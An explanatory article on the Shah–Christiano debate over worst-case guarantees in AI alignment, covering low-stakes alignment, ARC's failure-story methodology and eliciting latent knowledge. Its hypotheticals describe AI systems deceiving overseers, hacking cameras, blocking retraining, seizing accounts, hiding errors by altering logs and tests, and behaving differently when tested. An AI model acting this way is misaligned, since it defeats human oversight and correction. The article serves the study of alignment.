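# Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano on worst-case guarantees in AI alignment

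## What Shah and Christiano disagreed about

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Rohin Shah and Paul Christiano both work in the field, and since 2018 both have written about how strong a guarantee of good behavior researchers should look for. Christiano has searched for methods that work even in the worst case. Shah has liked that aim but doubted that anyone can show that a method meets it, and he tends to value a safety technique for the failures it removes, even if others remain. Their disagreement in writing is milder than a quarrel between worst-case and average-case thinking.

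### The researchers and the newsletter

Christiano is best known for work on human feedback. According to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he led alignment at OpenAI and invented reinforcement learning from human feedback there, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Christiano's *Publications* page includes two early applications to language, *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences* (2019) and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he now heads, and ran AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. When he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he saw a meaningful risk of irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term.

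Shah was a PhD student at Berkeley when he began the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly digest of new research. He sent the first issue on April 9, 2018, to himself and one test recipient. By May 2022 the newsletter had over 2,600 subscribers, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page. Shah is now a research scientist at Google DeepMind.

In the spring of 2021, Shah explained to readers how he writes newsletter entries, which have a summary and often an opinion. The summary contains statements that the work's authors would agree with, and the opinion gives Shah's own beliefs, whether or not the authors share them. He usually leaves claims he thinks are wrong out of the summary. If such a claim is central to the work, he keeps it and typically, though not always, records his disagreement in the opinion. He often lets authors comment on both parts before he publishes. He described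 these practices as habits and reserved the right to change them.

The rule determines what counts as evidence of Shah's view. A sentence in his summary of a post by Christiano is evidence of Christiano's view. The lack of an objection is only weak evidence that Shah agreed, since he sometimes left out a disagreement that he had voiced before or that would have taken too long to explain. Other people also wrote opinions for the newsletter. *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019), from CHAI, the Berkeley research center where Shah was studying, counted eight active summarizers, and each entry carries the name of whoever wrote it.

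### Two meanings of "worst case"

Christiano has used "worst case" in two senses. One is the worst case over inputs, which requires that a trained model not behave catastrophically on any input, however rare. The other is the worst case over facts, which requires that a training method work no matter what neural networks turn out to learn.

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano applied the worst-case standard to facts about the world. He looked for competitive methods, meaning ones that produce systems about as capable and cheap as those built without them, and wanted a method for which he could think of no plausible story that ends with an AI strategically deceiving its developers and resisting correction. Shah replied that he was "super on board" at a high level, and asked how one knows when such a story is compelling enough.

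A method can meet one standard and fail the other. Suppose a method produces a model with no catastrophic inputs, provided that neural networks form roughly human concepts. If they do, the model meets the worst-case standard for inputs. But as long as nobody knows whether they do, the method fails the worst-case standard for facts. The average-case standard is looser than both, since it only requires a system to behave well on typical inputs, or under the facts judged most likely.

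The reasons for being strict also differ. *Worst case thinking in AI alignment*, a post that sorts such reasons, distinguishes between facing an opponent and wanting a design that works generally. If an AI is searching for a harmful action that its overseers will miss, the search will find one even if such actions are rare, which is a reason to care about every input. A designer who wants generality is like a cryptographer who assumes that an eavesdropper reads every message. The cryptographer may think this unlikely on most days, but a scheme that is secure under that assumption also works when nobody is listening. Similarly, a design that works under pessimistic assumptions about the facts also works if the facts are more favorable.

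Neither standard is a forecast. Christiano gave a forecast on the podcast AXRP in 2021, when he guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, meaning on average over good and bad outcomes.

### The 2018 post and Shah's reply

The worst-case standard over inputs goes back to Christiano's "Techniques for optimizing worst-case performance", published on February 1, 2018. He thought good average performance on the training data was not enough, because even rare failures by a powerful system may do irreversible damage. He also thought the difficulty of improving worst-case performance was one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods might be impossible.

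Later developments have made this worry more credible. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, Christiano said that AI systems can become aware of a test and already adjust their behavior to what they believe an evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Such a system could do well on every input its developers try and still do badly on others.

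Christiano narrowed the task to preventing malign failures, in which a model applies its intelligence to the wrong goal, rather than benign ones, in which it makes mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. He narrowed it further by assuming the model would have an overseer much smarter than itself. He hoped to get this overseer from iterated amplification, his proposal to train an AI with feedback from humans who are helped by earlier AI assistants. Such an overseer could recognize a catastrophic output, so developers would then need a model that never produces one.

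A year later, Shah (2019) discussed Christiano's candidate techniques in *Alignment Newsletter #43*. He also posted nearly the same text as a comment on Christiano's post, and Christiano replied to some of it.

One candidate was adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the model fail, and developers train the model on those inputs. Christiano recognized a weakness in this approach. He supposed that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A day of searching would then find about 16 failures and a year about 24, while the world, which is far larger than any training run, would keep producing new ones. Shah found it plausible that an adversary with enough extra information would catch every failure, but he objected that it would be very hard to have a strong argument that it had.

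Verification means proving mathematically that no input leads to bad behavior. Shah called the need for a specification a likely deal-breaker, since nobody can write down precisely what people want from an AI. Christiano had suggested using a slow but trusted overseer as the specification. Shah thought this would take too many resources, because verification requires consulting the specification far more often than training does. Christiano replied that verification might add little to the total if the safety property is easy to satisfy and the task itself is hard. Shah agreed that the resources needed were not a clear obstruction.

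The last candidate was transparency, which means trying to see what a model is computing. Christiano argued that training makes a model intelligent only by rewarding what it does on the training data, so any machinery that a malign failure would use must already be running on that data, where researchers can look for it. Shah took this to assume that models do not generalize well beyond their training. Christiano said he was not assuming this, and Shah accepted the clarification. Shah still doubted that anyone could guarantee that the tools would reveal every failure in a form people understand.

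Shah was excited to see more research on all of these techniques, since they "cut out some additional failure modes". But he saw no reasons for optimism about getting a strong, semi-formal argument that a system would perform well in the worst case.

In the same issue, Shah showed that no AI can meet the standard over inputs unless it is limited in some way. Christiano had imagined an oracle that labels any sequence of observations and actions as catastrophic or not. Shah considered a case where the labels depend only on outcomes and the environment can do anything a computer could do. In that case, every catastrophic outcome occurs in some environment whatever the AI does, so no AI is safe in all environments. One must either restrict what the environment can do or judge the AI by its actions as well as the outcomes.

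### The low-stakes assumption

Christiano later worked with a restriction on the environment in *Low stakes alignment* (2021), which proposed solving alignment first for situations where a small number of an AI's decisions cannot do great harm and developers can therefore correct errors by retraining.

A hypothetical example shows why this assumption matters. An AI system decides one million refund claims and errs once in every 10,000, making 100 errors. If each costs the company $20, the total is $2,000, or a fifth of a cent per decision. Staff find the errors and retrain the system. If instead, in one of those 100 errors, the system used its access to the company's computers to block further retraining and take over the company's accounts, it would still be right 99.99% of the time. But that one error would cost far more than the other 99 combined, and nobody could correct it afterwards.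 An average-case standard would therefore be useless in the second case, even though it is good enough in the first.

The assumption also removes the worry about changed conditions, which researchers call distributional shift. Suppose a new kind of claim appears and the system errs on about 1 in 100 of the next 10,000 decisions, until retraining catches up. That adds about 100 errors and roughly doubles the cost, to $4,000. With low stakes, the company can let the system do badly in new conditions for a while and learn from them, so it does not have to anticipate every tricky case.

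Christiano formalized the idea. Let ρ be the most that a single decision can matter, T the number of decisions, and k the delay, counted in decisions, before the system has trained on the latest data. The goal is for the system's total result to fall short of an aligned system's by no more than a constant times ρk√T. He measures each decision's effect by assuming that the AI behaves well afterward, so the losses from separate decisions add up and the theory of online learning can bound their sum. Ignoring the constant, the bound for a million decisions with a delay of one is 1,000ρ. If ρ is $20, that is $20,000, or two cents per decision. But the bound guarantees nothing if ρ is everything the company owns, because it then permits a loss of a thousand times that amount.

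The proof works for convex problems, in which training cannot get stuck in a poor solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano expected something similar to hold and said he would revise his view if experiments showed otherwise.

The remaining problem is the quality of the training signal. Retraining corrects only errors that somebody recognizes. If the refund system learns to favor a fraud that no reviewer can detect, more training on the reviewers' verdicts will entrench that preference. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any large change must happen in small steps over thousands of days. He thought AI could still do enormous harm there, "in a thousand tiny pieces", if humans cannot understand the steps. He did not think the real world was low-stakes. He split alignment roughly into the low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes,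 and started with the first because he knew how to define it.

Shah viewed the proposal favorably, and more so after he talked to Christiano. In a draft opinion posted under the essay, he liked the low-stakes assumption as a way to ignore distributional shift for the time being, but thought other simplifications were about as clean, such as assuming that the AI is trying to optimize the true reward function. Christiano asked what that would mean when several reasonable reward functions agree on the training data and diverge on a new input. He added that low stakes is a fact about the problem a developer faces, so the assumption doesn't help a method that creates high stakes of its own. Shah then revised his opinion, and wrote in the published version that an assumption about the environment is "a lot nicer" than one about the AI, because the environment is an input to the problem and the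 AI's behavior is the output, and an assumption about an input is harder to exploit unfairly.

### How strong the disagreement was

On the standard over inputs, Shah and Christiano wanted the same research done, but Shah expected less from it. Christiano also found all the techniques very difficult and called part of his hope highly speculative, but he had seen no convincing deal-breaker and thought the techniques might work in combination.

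Shah does not claim in any of these opinions that average-case methods suffice, and some of his other writing is hard to reconcile with that claim. In *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety*, Shah (2019) said that mistakes in long-term AI safety can be extremely harmful. He thought it extremely unlikely that an AI would take an irreversible catastrophic action by accident, and was much more worried about one that works against people and takes such an action on purpose. Good behavior on typical inputs offers little protection against such an AI. Shah's *AI alignment 2018-2019 review* also lists as a goal that an agent should keep humans in control "even in the worst case", though a survey of other people's work is weaker evidence of his own view than a signed opinion.

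Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) has meanwhile come to describe its goal as making catastrophes acceptably rare. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes estimating how often a model will cause a catastrophe, with an estimator that holds up against adversaries, and training the model until the estimate is low enough. This is still far stricter than requiring good behavior on typical inputs, but it no longer requires a proof that the model will never cause a catastrophe.

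## How Christiano searches for a method that survives the worst case

In *My research methodology*, Christiano describes how he searches on paper for a method that meets the worst-case standard for facts. He proposes a method, tries to think of a way it could go badly wrong, and then revises it.

### The procedure

Christiano starts with an unaligned benchmark, a way of training capable AI that takes no special care over safety. He then proposes a safe method that might compete with it and looks for a failure story, a plausible, concrete account of how the method leads to an uncompetitive system or to egregious misalignment. By egregious misalignment, he means AI that is deceptive and resists correction. One such story is enough for him to reject the method, even if he doubts it will come true.

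The first version of a failure story is usually vague, so Christiano adds details, such as what the model has learned and how it fools people. If the details contradict each other, he drops the story. If the story conflicts with something he is willing to assume about the world, he states the assumption and discards every story that violates it. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, people could use AI to do about as well for themselves. If the story passes both tests, he changes the method or looks for a new one. If he can't think of any failure story, he makes the method more precise, because it is easier to find failures in a precise method.

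Christiano counts two outcomes as success. One is a precise algorithm for which he still can't tell a failure story. He would then build and test it. The other is a general account of why alignment might be impossible, based on the stories that ruled out particular methods. He hopes such an account would show the fundamental difficulties and which extra assumptions any working method needs.

A commenter on the essay put the goal in logical form: there exists an alignment method such that, for every plausible world, the method is safe. Computer scientists use a technique called counterexample-guided synthesis for problems of this form. Suppose a computer has to find a program that returns the larger of two numbers. It first tries "return the first number", and a checker finds that this fails on 1 and 2. It then tries "return the second number", which works on that pair but fails on 2 and 1.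 The next candidate has to work on both pairs, so it compares the numbers, and the checker finds no failure. At each step, the computer only looks for a program that works on a short list of inputs, and then for an input that breaks that program, so it never has to consider all programs and all inputs at once.

In Christiano's version, failure stories replace the inputs. A checker can often prove that a finished program has no counterexample, but Christiano did not expect to have a proof of safety. At best, he hoped for some convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a failure story. The procedure also depends on his judgment of which stories are plausible, which Shah questioned.

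### Three rounds

Christiano's first example is training from human feedback. An AI learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after it takes certain actions. People rate the predicted videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the AI searches for plans that would get high ratings.

In the failure story, the AI's model of the world becomes better than that of the people rating the videos. Some plans then involve gaining influence in ways that people can't see and using it to hack the cameras so that they show fake footage. That footage can look better than anything that could really happen, so the search picks such a plan. Christiano suggested, for example, that the AI might set configuration files that open a security hole nobody understands, or send a harmless-looking email that recruits an outside attacker. He thought this kind of failure was pretty likely eventually,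 but far from certain. For his purposes, the story only had to be consistent with what he knew.

With iterated amplification, AI assistants can point out consequences that the raters missed. The story in which it fails involves inaccessible information, which a model may have learned but humans can neither check directly nor obtain by training the model on what they can check. For example, developers can train a model to predict what Alice will say by comparing its predictions with what she says. The model may represent her thoughts in order to do this, but nobody can check a report of those thoughts in the same way.

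The assistants don't solve this, because they handle a hard question by breaking it into easier ones they can already answer. In his interview with Filan on AXRP, Christiano gave the height of the Eiffel Tower as a fact that doesn't break down like this, because somebody has to go and look. Training builds many such facts into a network, but the network can't necessarily repeat the process by which it learned them.

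Suppose that a model's predictions about events off camera, such as what code is running on a computer, are both inaccessible and valuable. Developers who don't use these predictions will fall behind those who do, so the method is uncompetitive. If developers do use them, the AI may again find a plan in which computers out of view hack the cameras, and no assistant can warn the developers. Christiano compared people who use only accessible information to a company that makes every decision by testing which option scores better on an easily measured quantity. Such a company would let its code decay and use up its customers' goodwill, because the tests don't measure either.

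An obvious remedy is to train the model to answer questions about the hidden facts and check that its answers are plausible and consistent, but a model can pass these checks by working out which answers will satisfy its trainers. Asked whether Alice is happy, it would give whatever answer the questioner finds most believable. This may be simpler to learn than reporting what the model has learned about Alice, and it scores at least as well. Christiano concluded that amplification probably could not solve alignment alone, though in 2020 he still considered it by far the best concrete strategy to scale up. Shah thought inaccessible information was an important idea but deceptively hard to reason about.

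Imitative generalization tries to put what a model learns into a form that people can use. Christiano described it to Filan as searching for a reference manual to give to people instead of searching for a neural network. People take the manual's contents as true and use it to predict the data, such as the next part of a video. The goal is to find a manual that seems plausible to them and leads to good predictions. If people can predict the video from a manual they understand, they may also be able to use it to tell whether something has hacked the camera.

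In this failure story, the model describes the world in terms of atoms. Suppose the best manual uses a million bits to describe how atoms behave and how their positions determine the recorded video. Another 5,000 bits would explain which groups of atoms are people. Adding them would make the manual longer, and so less probable before anyone looks at the data, without improving its predictions. The search therefore leaves them out, and people can use the resulting manual to find out where the atoms are but not whether anyone is in the room.

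Christiano then noticed that this story is inconsistent, because the computer that runs the simulation is part of the world and can't simulate itself and its surroundings in full physical detail. In a slightly revised story that avoids this problem, the model has to treat some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts can still be lower-level than human ones, or alien, and the manual can still leave out the link to what people care about. He decided that this version could probably happen, and went back to improving or replacing imitative generalization.

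### Reasons for the higher bar

Christiano admitted that there may be no method that meets this standard. If there is one, he thought searching for it might be easier in some ways than searching for a method that merely works in practice. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often faster than finding out how it behaves, so he can go through methods quickly. He can also use simple or extreme toy cases, since a method for the worst case has to handle those too. A method that survives many imagined failures has a good chance of working even if nobody can forecast what AI will look like or how fast it will advance.

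A commenter accepted only the last of these reasons. The commenter argued that one has to understand how a method behaves to show that there is no plausible story in which it fails, and that solutions to toy problems often fail on real ones. Christiano replied that he was still a long way from a method that handled even the toy cases, so quick iteration would help for a while. He suspected that a method that handled them would have the right basic shape, but said that how close it would be to working was an open question.

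Christiano guessed that there was a 25–50% chance of finding a method with no plausible story of egregious misalignment. He defended the upper end of this range with what he called "a soup of optimistic intuitions". He thought that people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. He also felt that egregious misalignment should be avoidable. When a commenter objected that it is the default result of optimizing hard for almost anything, Christiano compared it to insecure software, which may also be the default but still comes from an avoidable mistake.

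Other readers doubted that the learned models in his stories were realistic, since no neural network will work purely by simulating physics or by deducing facts from a list of axioms. Christiano agreed, but he expected powerful models to do similar things as part of their reasoning. He also knew of no alignment method that works because a model is complicated. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but also more likely to have parts they can't. So he doubted that a method that fails on simple reasoning would work on complex reasoning. If a method worked on simple reasoning but failed on complex reasoning, he would take up the complex cases next.

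This answers the objection that the stories are too simple to be relevant, but the standard still has a drawback. Christiano would reject a method that works on every network anyone ever trains if it depends on a fact about networks that could plausibly have been false.

Christiano wanted applied work to run in parallel with this theoretical search, because he saw about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insight was coming and that empirical work was all that mattered. Even a very good algorithm would need orders of magnitude more investment in applied work than in theory. Only experiments could show, for example, whether a safe method costs 1.01 times as much as an unsafe one or 101 times as much. They might also reveal problems that nobody had thought of, or facts that make alignment easier, and he wanted to learn about both early.

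### Eliciting latent knowledge

In December 2021, ARC published *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a long example of the procedure in use, which it recommended in *ARC's first technical report* as the clearest way to understand its methodology. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the camera will show and picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people, so it might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To prevent this, they wanted to train a "reporter", an added part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

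Training the reporter on easy cases, where people know the answer, may not keep it honest in hard ones, because training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator looks up what the AI's own model contains about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video. They give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so easy cases can't distinguish them. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistakes.

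Christiano and his co-authors then played a game in which a "builder" proposes a way to get the direct translator and a "breaker" looks for a case where it fails. The builder first suggests having someone operate the vault, try to fool other people, and label the data afterwards. This rules out a reporter that copies an ordinary viewer. But a reporter could check for tricks a human might invent more thoroughly than any viewer and still miss an attack based on physics that no human knows.

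So the builder adds AI assistants that help people learn the missing science. The breaker replies that gradient descent, which adjusts a network to reduce its errors, may produce some knowledge with far less computation than any process that people can follow. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, a system that explains why each protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train than one that only predicts the shape, which would make the method uncompetitive.

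The builder next turns to imitative generalization, which has the same problem as in Christiano's earlier essay. The best model of the world might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond". This is an ontology mismatch, and the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* lists arbitrarily severe mismatches among the features that make the problem especially hard.

Better data did not separate the two reporters, so the builder tries penalties. A penalty on complexity favors the direct translator while the AI's model is small. But as the model grows, the translator may need more and more complicated rules, while simulating a human gets no more complex. Christiano and his coauthors found a penalty on computation more promising, because a translator can reuse inferences the AI has already made. This penalty would need training questions hard enough for that saving to matter, which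 they left open for further research.

Christiano and colleagues said they were interested in the worst case because a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning, before anyone could develop another. They were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress toward a solution or toward a clear sense of why the problem is hard. Christiano told Filan that by then he would pretty much know whether the theoretical work was making progress, and could wind it down if it wasn't.

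### The theory since then

ARC has since concentrated on an earlier step, explaining why a neural network behaves as it does. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano describes a plan to find such explanations during training, use them to predict how a model will behave in new situations, and then train against the bad behavior they predict. The plan depends on two bets. He considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but gives less than even odds that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

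The explanations have to be "mechanistic", which roughly means they can't rely on the assumption that unseen behavior resembles observed behavior. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center who does not speak for the whole organization, illustrates this with prime factors. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and finds 520 even and 480 odd. Ordinary sampling gives 40/1,000, or 0.04. A mechanistic estimate starts from the assumption that even and odd are equally common and that the scores are unrelated. It adds only the 40 extra points actually found, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. If the starting assumptions are wrong, someone has to find the structure that makes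 them wrong and include it in the estimate.

Sampling a neural network's answers would not reveal that it behaves well only on tests, but an estimate based on how the network works might.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has had its clearest success so far with networks that have random weights. For simple networks of this kind, it has an algorithm that estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling does, and it has started a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on its methods. But training gives a useful network structure that a random one lacks. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single nontrivial case of such structure, and continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". Christiano writes in the comments on *Returning to ARC* that ARC can't yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

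David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, has also objected that some of a network's behavior has no explanation inside the network. A model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the words appear together in its training data. But if researchers may accept that as a brute fact, they might also accept the model's good behavior whenever someone asks for it as a brute fact, and could miss deception. Christiano answered in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to accept brute facts only about the outside data. It would look for the simplest such facts that account for the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. He said ARC could test this part of the plan quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it can't do yet.

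The diamond problem is also still open. ARC has deprioritized its work on detecting when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons. Christiano thinks he has some idea of how to refer to the diamond itself, as the cause of what the camera shows, but he says this idea is far from complete.

Christiano still wants the plan to work in a version of the worst case about the facts, where competitive training reliably produces models that do whatever training rewards, including hiding bad behavior. He argues that other approaches rely on developers being able to prevent this by adjusting training without losing much performance. But he now presents ARC's work as a backup. He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into building scientific understanding.

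Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Success would require techniques that work for real networks. His 2021 estimate was higher, at 25–50%, but it was for finding a method that looks sound in theory, with no deadline. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

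## Deciding when a failure story counts

Christiano's procedure requires someone to decide when an imagined failure is good enough to rule out a method. In the comments on *My research methodology* in 2021, Shah asked how to make that decision, and Christiano replied at length.

### Old objections to iterated amplification

Shah recognized the procedure as a counterexample-guided loop and liked it for that reason. His question about failure stories came from a particular case.

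Around 2016, people pointed out that iterated amplification would struggle with translation if the people giving feedback knew only one of the two languages. Much of a translator's knowledge comes from patterns in huge amounts of text, and someone who speaks only English can't recover it by splitting a question into smaller ones. Shah thought the later argument about inaccessible information was mostly a clearer and more general version of this objection, which Christiano had probably made himself. Shah asked what had changed to make Christiano start working on a different algorithm.

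Christiano replied that he considers a failure story "basically plausible until proven implausible", so his bar for counting one is pretty low. He doubted there was ever a time when he couldn't tell a story about how iterated amplification might fail, except perhaps while he was halfway through writing an early version of the proposal. He had been asking what a solution would look like, and he saw no clean line between making big changes to an algorithm and switching to a new one.

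Until mid-2017, he thought something like amplification might work without too many big changes. When he first discussed the translation example, at a workshop in about 2016, he supposed the learning could happen inside the amplified system. Amplification imitates a huge tree of people who pass parts of a question to one another, and such a tree might study the foreign texts and work out the language. The open problem would be keeping the tree aligned while it learned.

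By 2021 Christiano saw a bigger obstacle. If one branch of the tree summarizes the first half of the texts and another summarizes the second half, the model can't memorize the summaries because they are too large, and it can't redo them for each translation because that takes too much computation. He said even this argument was not super obvious and nobody had written it up very cleanly.

Christiano's views changed more slowly after 2016, when he moved to applied work, but by early 2018 he thought the approach needed more fundamental ingredients. An OpenAI colleague he discussed this with was never as worried, partly because the colleague wanted something good enough to work in practice. Another commenter, Wei Dai, asked why Christiano had denied any new pessimism about amplification in his essay on inaccessible information, a month before he published the idea behind imitative generalization.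 Christiano answered that the essay covered the same kinds of hard cases as a post from a year and a half earlier, and that he had meant to explain his views better rather than announce a change.

Shah said that this made sense. But it also means that a failure story can meet the low bar without showing whether to repair the method or replace it. Christiano had failure stories about amplification for years and kept working on it. He took them as evidence that the method was unfinished.

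### A worry that applies to every algorithm

Shah also posted a draft of his newsletter entry in the comments. He called himself a big fan of having a candidate algorithm in mind, because it is easier to get lost when reasoning about superintelligent AI in general. But his core worry was that developers can't fully control what patterns of thought an algorithm learns or how these will behave in new circumstances, and he felt he could raise this against any algorithm. If it counts as a failure story, every proposal fails immediately and the search can't make progress. Shah saw algorithms as ways to "chip away at the problem" by giving developers more and more control. He supposed that Christiano had a better-defined sense of what counts as a valid failure, which made the procedure more useful for Christiano than it would be for him.

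Shah's draft summary includes two failure stories that are not in Christiano's essay. In one, an AI trained on human feedback writes a well-researched report on whether fetuses are moral patients, having calculated that the report will increase partisanship and lead to civil war. In the other, an AI learns a language from a large amount of text and seeks power whenever it works in that language, and its overseer may not be able to detect this. But Shah had trouble saying why stories like these should count if the general worry doesn't.

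Christiano replied that the general worry wasn't quite what he was looking for, because a story has to describe how something bad happens. He was willing to start with a trivial story, in which the algorithm fails and harm follows, and then test its plausibility by making it more concrete. He considers a story plausible only if there is some plausible way to fill in all the details, such as how the model is thinking and why that leads it to kill people.

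Christiano would usually begin a failure story with the kind of model that training produced, which had to behave well in training and do harm elsewhere. He would then try to rule the story out by finding another model that did even better in training, or that training would produce more readily, since developers would then get that model instead. If the story survived, he would add more details. Sometimes he would settle for an argument that the details could be filled in, for example that a big enough model could certainly compute some quantity.

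Christiano asks for very little evidence that a failure story will come true, but he does want the story to explain how the harm would happen.

Shah then turned his worry into a template that he thought met this test:

1. Developers train a model to do some task.
2. When they design the training, they overlook a circumstance that might arise.
3. The model learns a rule that works in every circumstance they considered but fails in the one they overlooked.
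4. That circumstance arises in the real world, and the model fails.

Shah assumed that the model has enough freedom of action to do something unsafe. He thought that only a proof that the constraints on the model can't fail in any circumstance would rule this out, and that such a proof was nearly impossible to get. He did not argue that any of this was probable. He admitted that he usually couldn't name the overlooked circumstance, since overseers with AI assistants can presumably think of anything he can. As analogies, he mentioned that people had to learn new behavior when COVID-19 hit, and that someone teleported to a universe with different physics would die at once.

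Christiano said this was basically where he starts. He would then ask what about the rule and the circumstance causes the model to kill people.

Ofer, another commenter, wrote a general story that went a little further. Many alignment methods use helper models to train or check other models. Suppose that any helper good enough to be useful is also complex enough to be egregiously misaligned without researchers noticing in time. Then at some point researchers will train a misaligned helper and have no trustworthy helper to catch it. This story ends in egregious misalignment and depends on an assumption researchers could examine, but it still doesn't explain why training would make the helper deceptive.

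### From a lost file to deception

An invented example shows how much Christiano's question adds. A company trains a coding assistant by penalizing it whenever it runs a delete command without the user's permission, and the assistant learns never to do so. The company then moves to a new storage system that has no delete command. Each night, the system erases any file that isn't listed in its index. While tidying the index, the assistant removes 300 entries that look like duplicates, and the system erases those 300 files that night.

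This story fits Shah's template, but it isn't egregious misalignment, because the assistant hasn't deceived anyone or resisted correction. When the company asks what happened, the assistant says it changed the index. The company restores the files from a backup and adds the new storage system to the training data.

For the story to end in strategic deception, the assistant has to know what it did and be able to tell when people won't notice. There also has to be a reason training would favor hiding errors. Suppose the assistant makes 500 errors in training, reviewers find 470 of them unaided, and the assistant loses one point for every error they learn about. An assistant that reports all its errors loses 500 points, while one that reports none loses 470, so training favors concealment. If the assistant then alters the logs to hide the lost files, and tampers with the tests the company would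 use to retrain it, the result is egregious misalignment.

The company could respond by halving the penalty for errors that the assistant reports. The assistant would then lose 250 points by reporting every error and still lose 470 by reporting none. But it would lose only 235 by reporting just the 470 errors that reviewers would find anyway. It wouldn't need to predict the reviewers perfectly, since hiding an error improves its expected score whenever they have less than a 50% chance of finding it. If the company drops the penalty for reported errors altogether, hiding them no longer helps the assistant. But then the assistant has little incentive to avoid errors, and the method may be uncompetitive.

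Christiano's requirement therefore answers part of Shah's objection. The same overlooked circumstance can lead to a lost file under one training method and to deception under another. The details help distinguish the two cases, so the general worry alone doesn't rule out every algorithm equally.

However, Shah also worried about circumstances nobody has thought of. A method could pass Christiano's test and still fail in such circumstances, because nobody could have told a concrete story about the failure beforehand. How much this matters depends on how good people are at imagining failures. Dai had become much more pessimistic about alignment because of cryptography, where even systems with supposed proofs of security have failed. In Christiano's experience, theorists can usually describe possible attacks on a practical system quite easily, and the main problem is that people don't make security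 a priority. He said he might become more pessimistic if he went through concrete cases where an analysis had been wrong in subtle and surprising ways.

### How much detail is enough

In principle, Christiano could keep asking for more detail about a failure story until he had specified the whole model, but that might mean filling in a billion parameters one by one. Instead, he lets himself question any part of the story, but only a limited number of times before he has to "admit that it seems plausible enough". He agreed with Shah that this involves discretion.

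People can disagree about when a failure story is complete enough to count. One reader thought the story against imitative generalization was missing a step. They asked why people wouldn't notice that their manual left out facts they care about, and send the AI back to look for a better one before relying on it. Someone who wanted that question answered first would have taken longer than Christiano to reject the method.

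In *My research methodology*, Christiano compared his failure stories to the hard cases that computer scientists use to test algorithms. A computer scientist who thinks an algorithm is slow on a certain kind of network can write down every point and connection in an example, but nobody can describe the world that completely. Christiano accepted that this gives computer scientists a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case, but he thought the difference was usually one of degree, since they rarely need to write out the whole network. He also noted that early cryptographers worked with informal stories about how someone might learn a secret, and only gradually arrived at precise definitions. Still, he saw the problem's imprecision as a big reason to be more skeptical about alignment than about other theoretical problems.

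Another commenter asked how strict Christiano's standard was and proposed a scale with five levels:

1. **Naive alignment:** researchers are satisfied if they can tell a story about how the method works.
2. **Typical-case alignment:** they try hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. **Worst-case alignment:** they try hard and can't think of any plausible failure.
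4. **Ordinary paranoia:** they can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. **Security mindset:** they can also write out an argument that the method won't fail, using fairly concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter expected many AI labs to stop at the first level and the better ones to stop at the second, which is close to the average-case standard. They put Christiano at the third. A method can pass at the second level and still fail at the third if the only failure researchers can think of has a 5% chance of happening. But the commenter pointed out that how strict Christiano's standard is depends on what "plausible" means. It is close to ordinary paranoia if almost any story counts as plausible, and close to typical-case alignment if few do.

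Christiano replied that plausibility is a spectrum and doesn't need a firm line. He didn't think the third and fourth levels were very different. Over time, the most plausible remaining failure should become less and less plausible, until it is obviously completely implausible. He saw the fifth level as a further stopping point, and expected experiments to replace more of the theory as researchers got closer to it.

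This is close to Shah's idea of chipping away at the problem. Christiano wants to continue until the remaining failures are absurd, but he also expects to get there gradually. His answer still doesn't give other researchers a way to reach the same verdicts. In a later review of the essay, Ben Pace called it a judgment call whether a failure story is plausible and whether an algorithm is precise enough. *How to do theoretical research, a personal perspective* describes the essay as a high-level picture of the research loop that lacks detail about the steps.

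Shah told Christiano that discretion was the part where he didn't think he could replicate Christiano's intuitions, at least not yet. He didn't think they disagreed, and said he could probably have made this clearer in his draft opinion. His comment was about what he could do himself, not how good the methodology was "on some absolute scale".

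## Relying on experiments instead of assuming the worst

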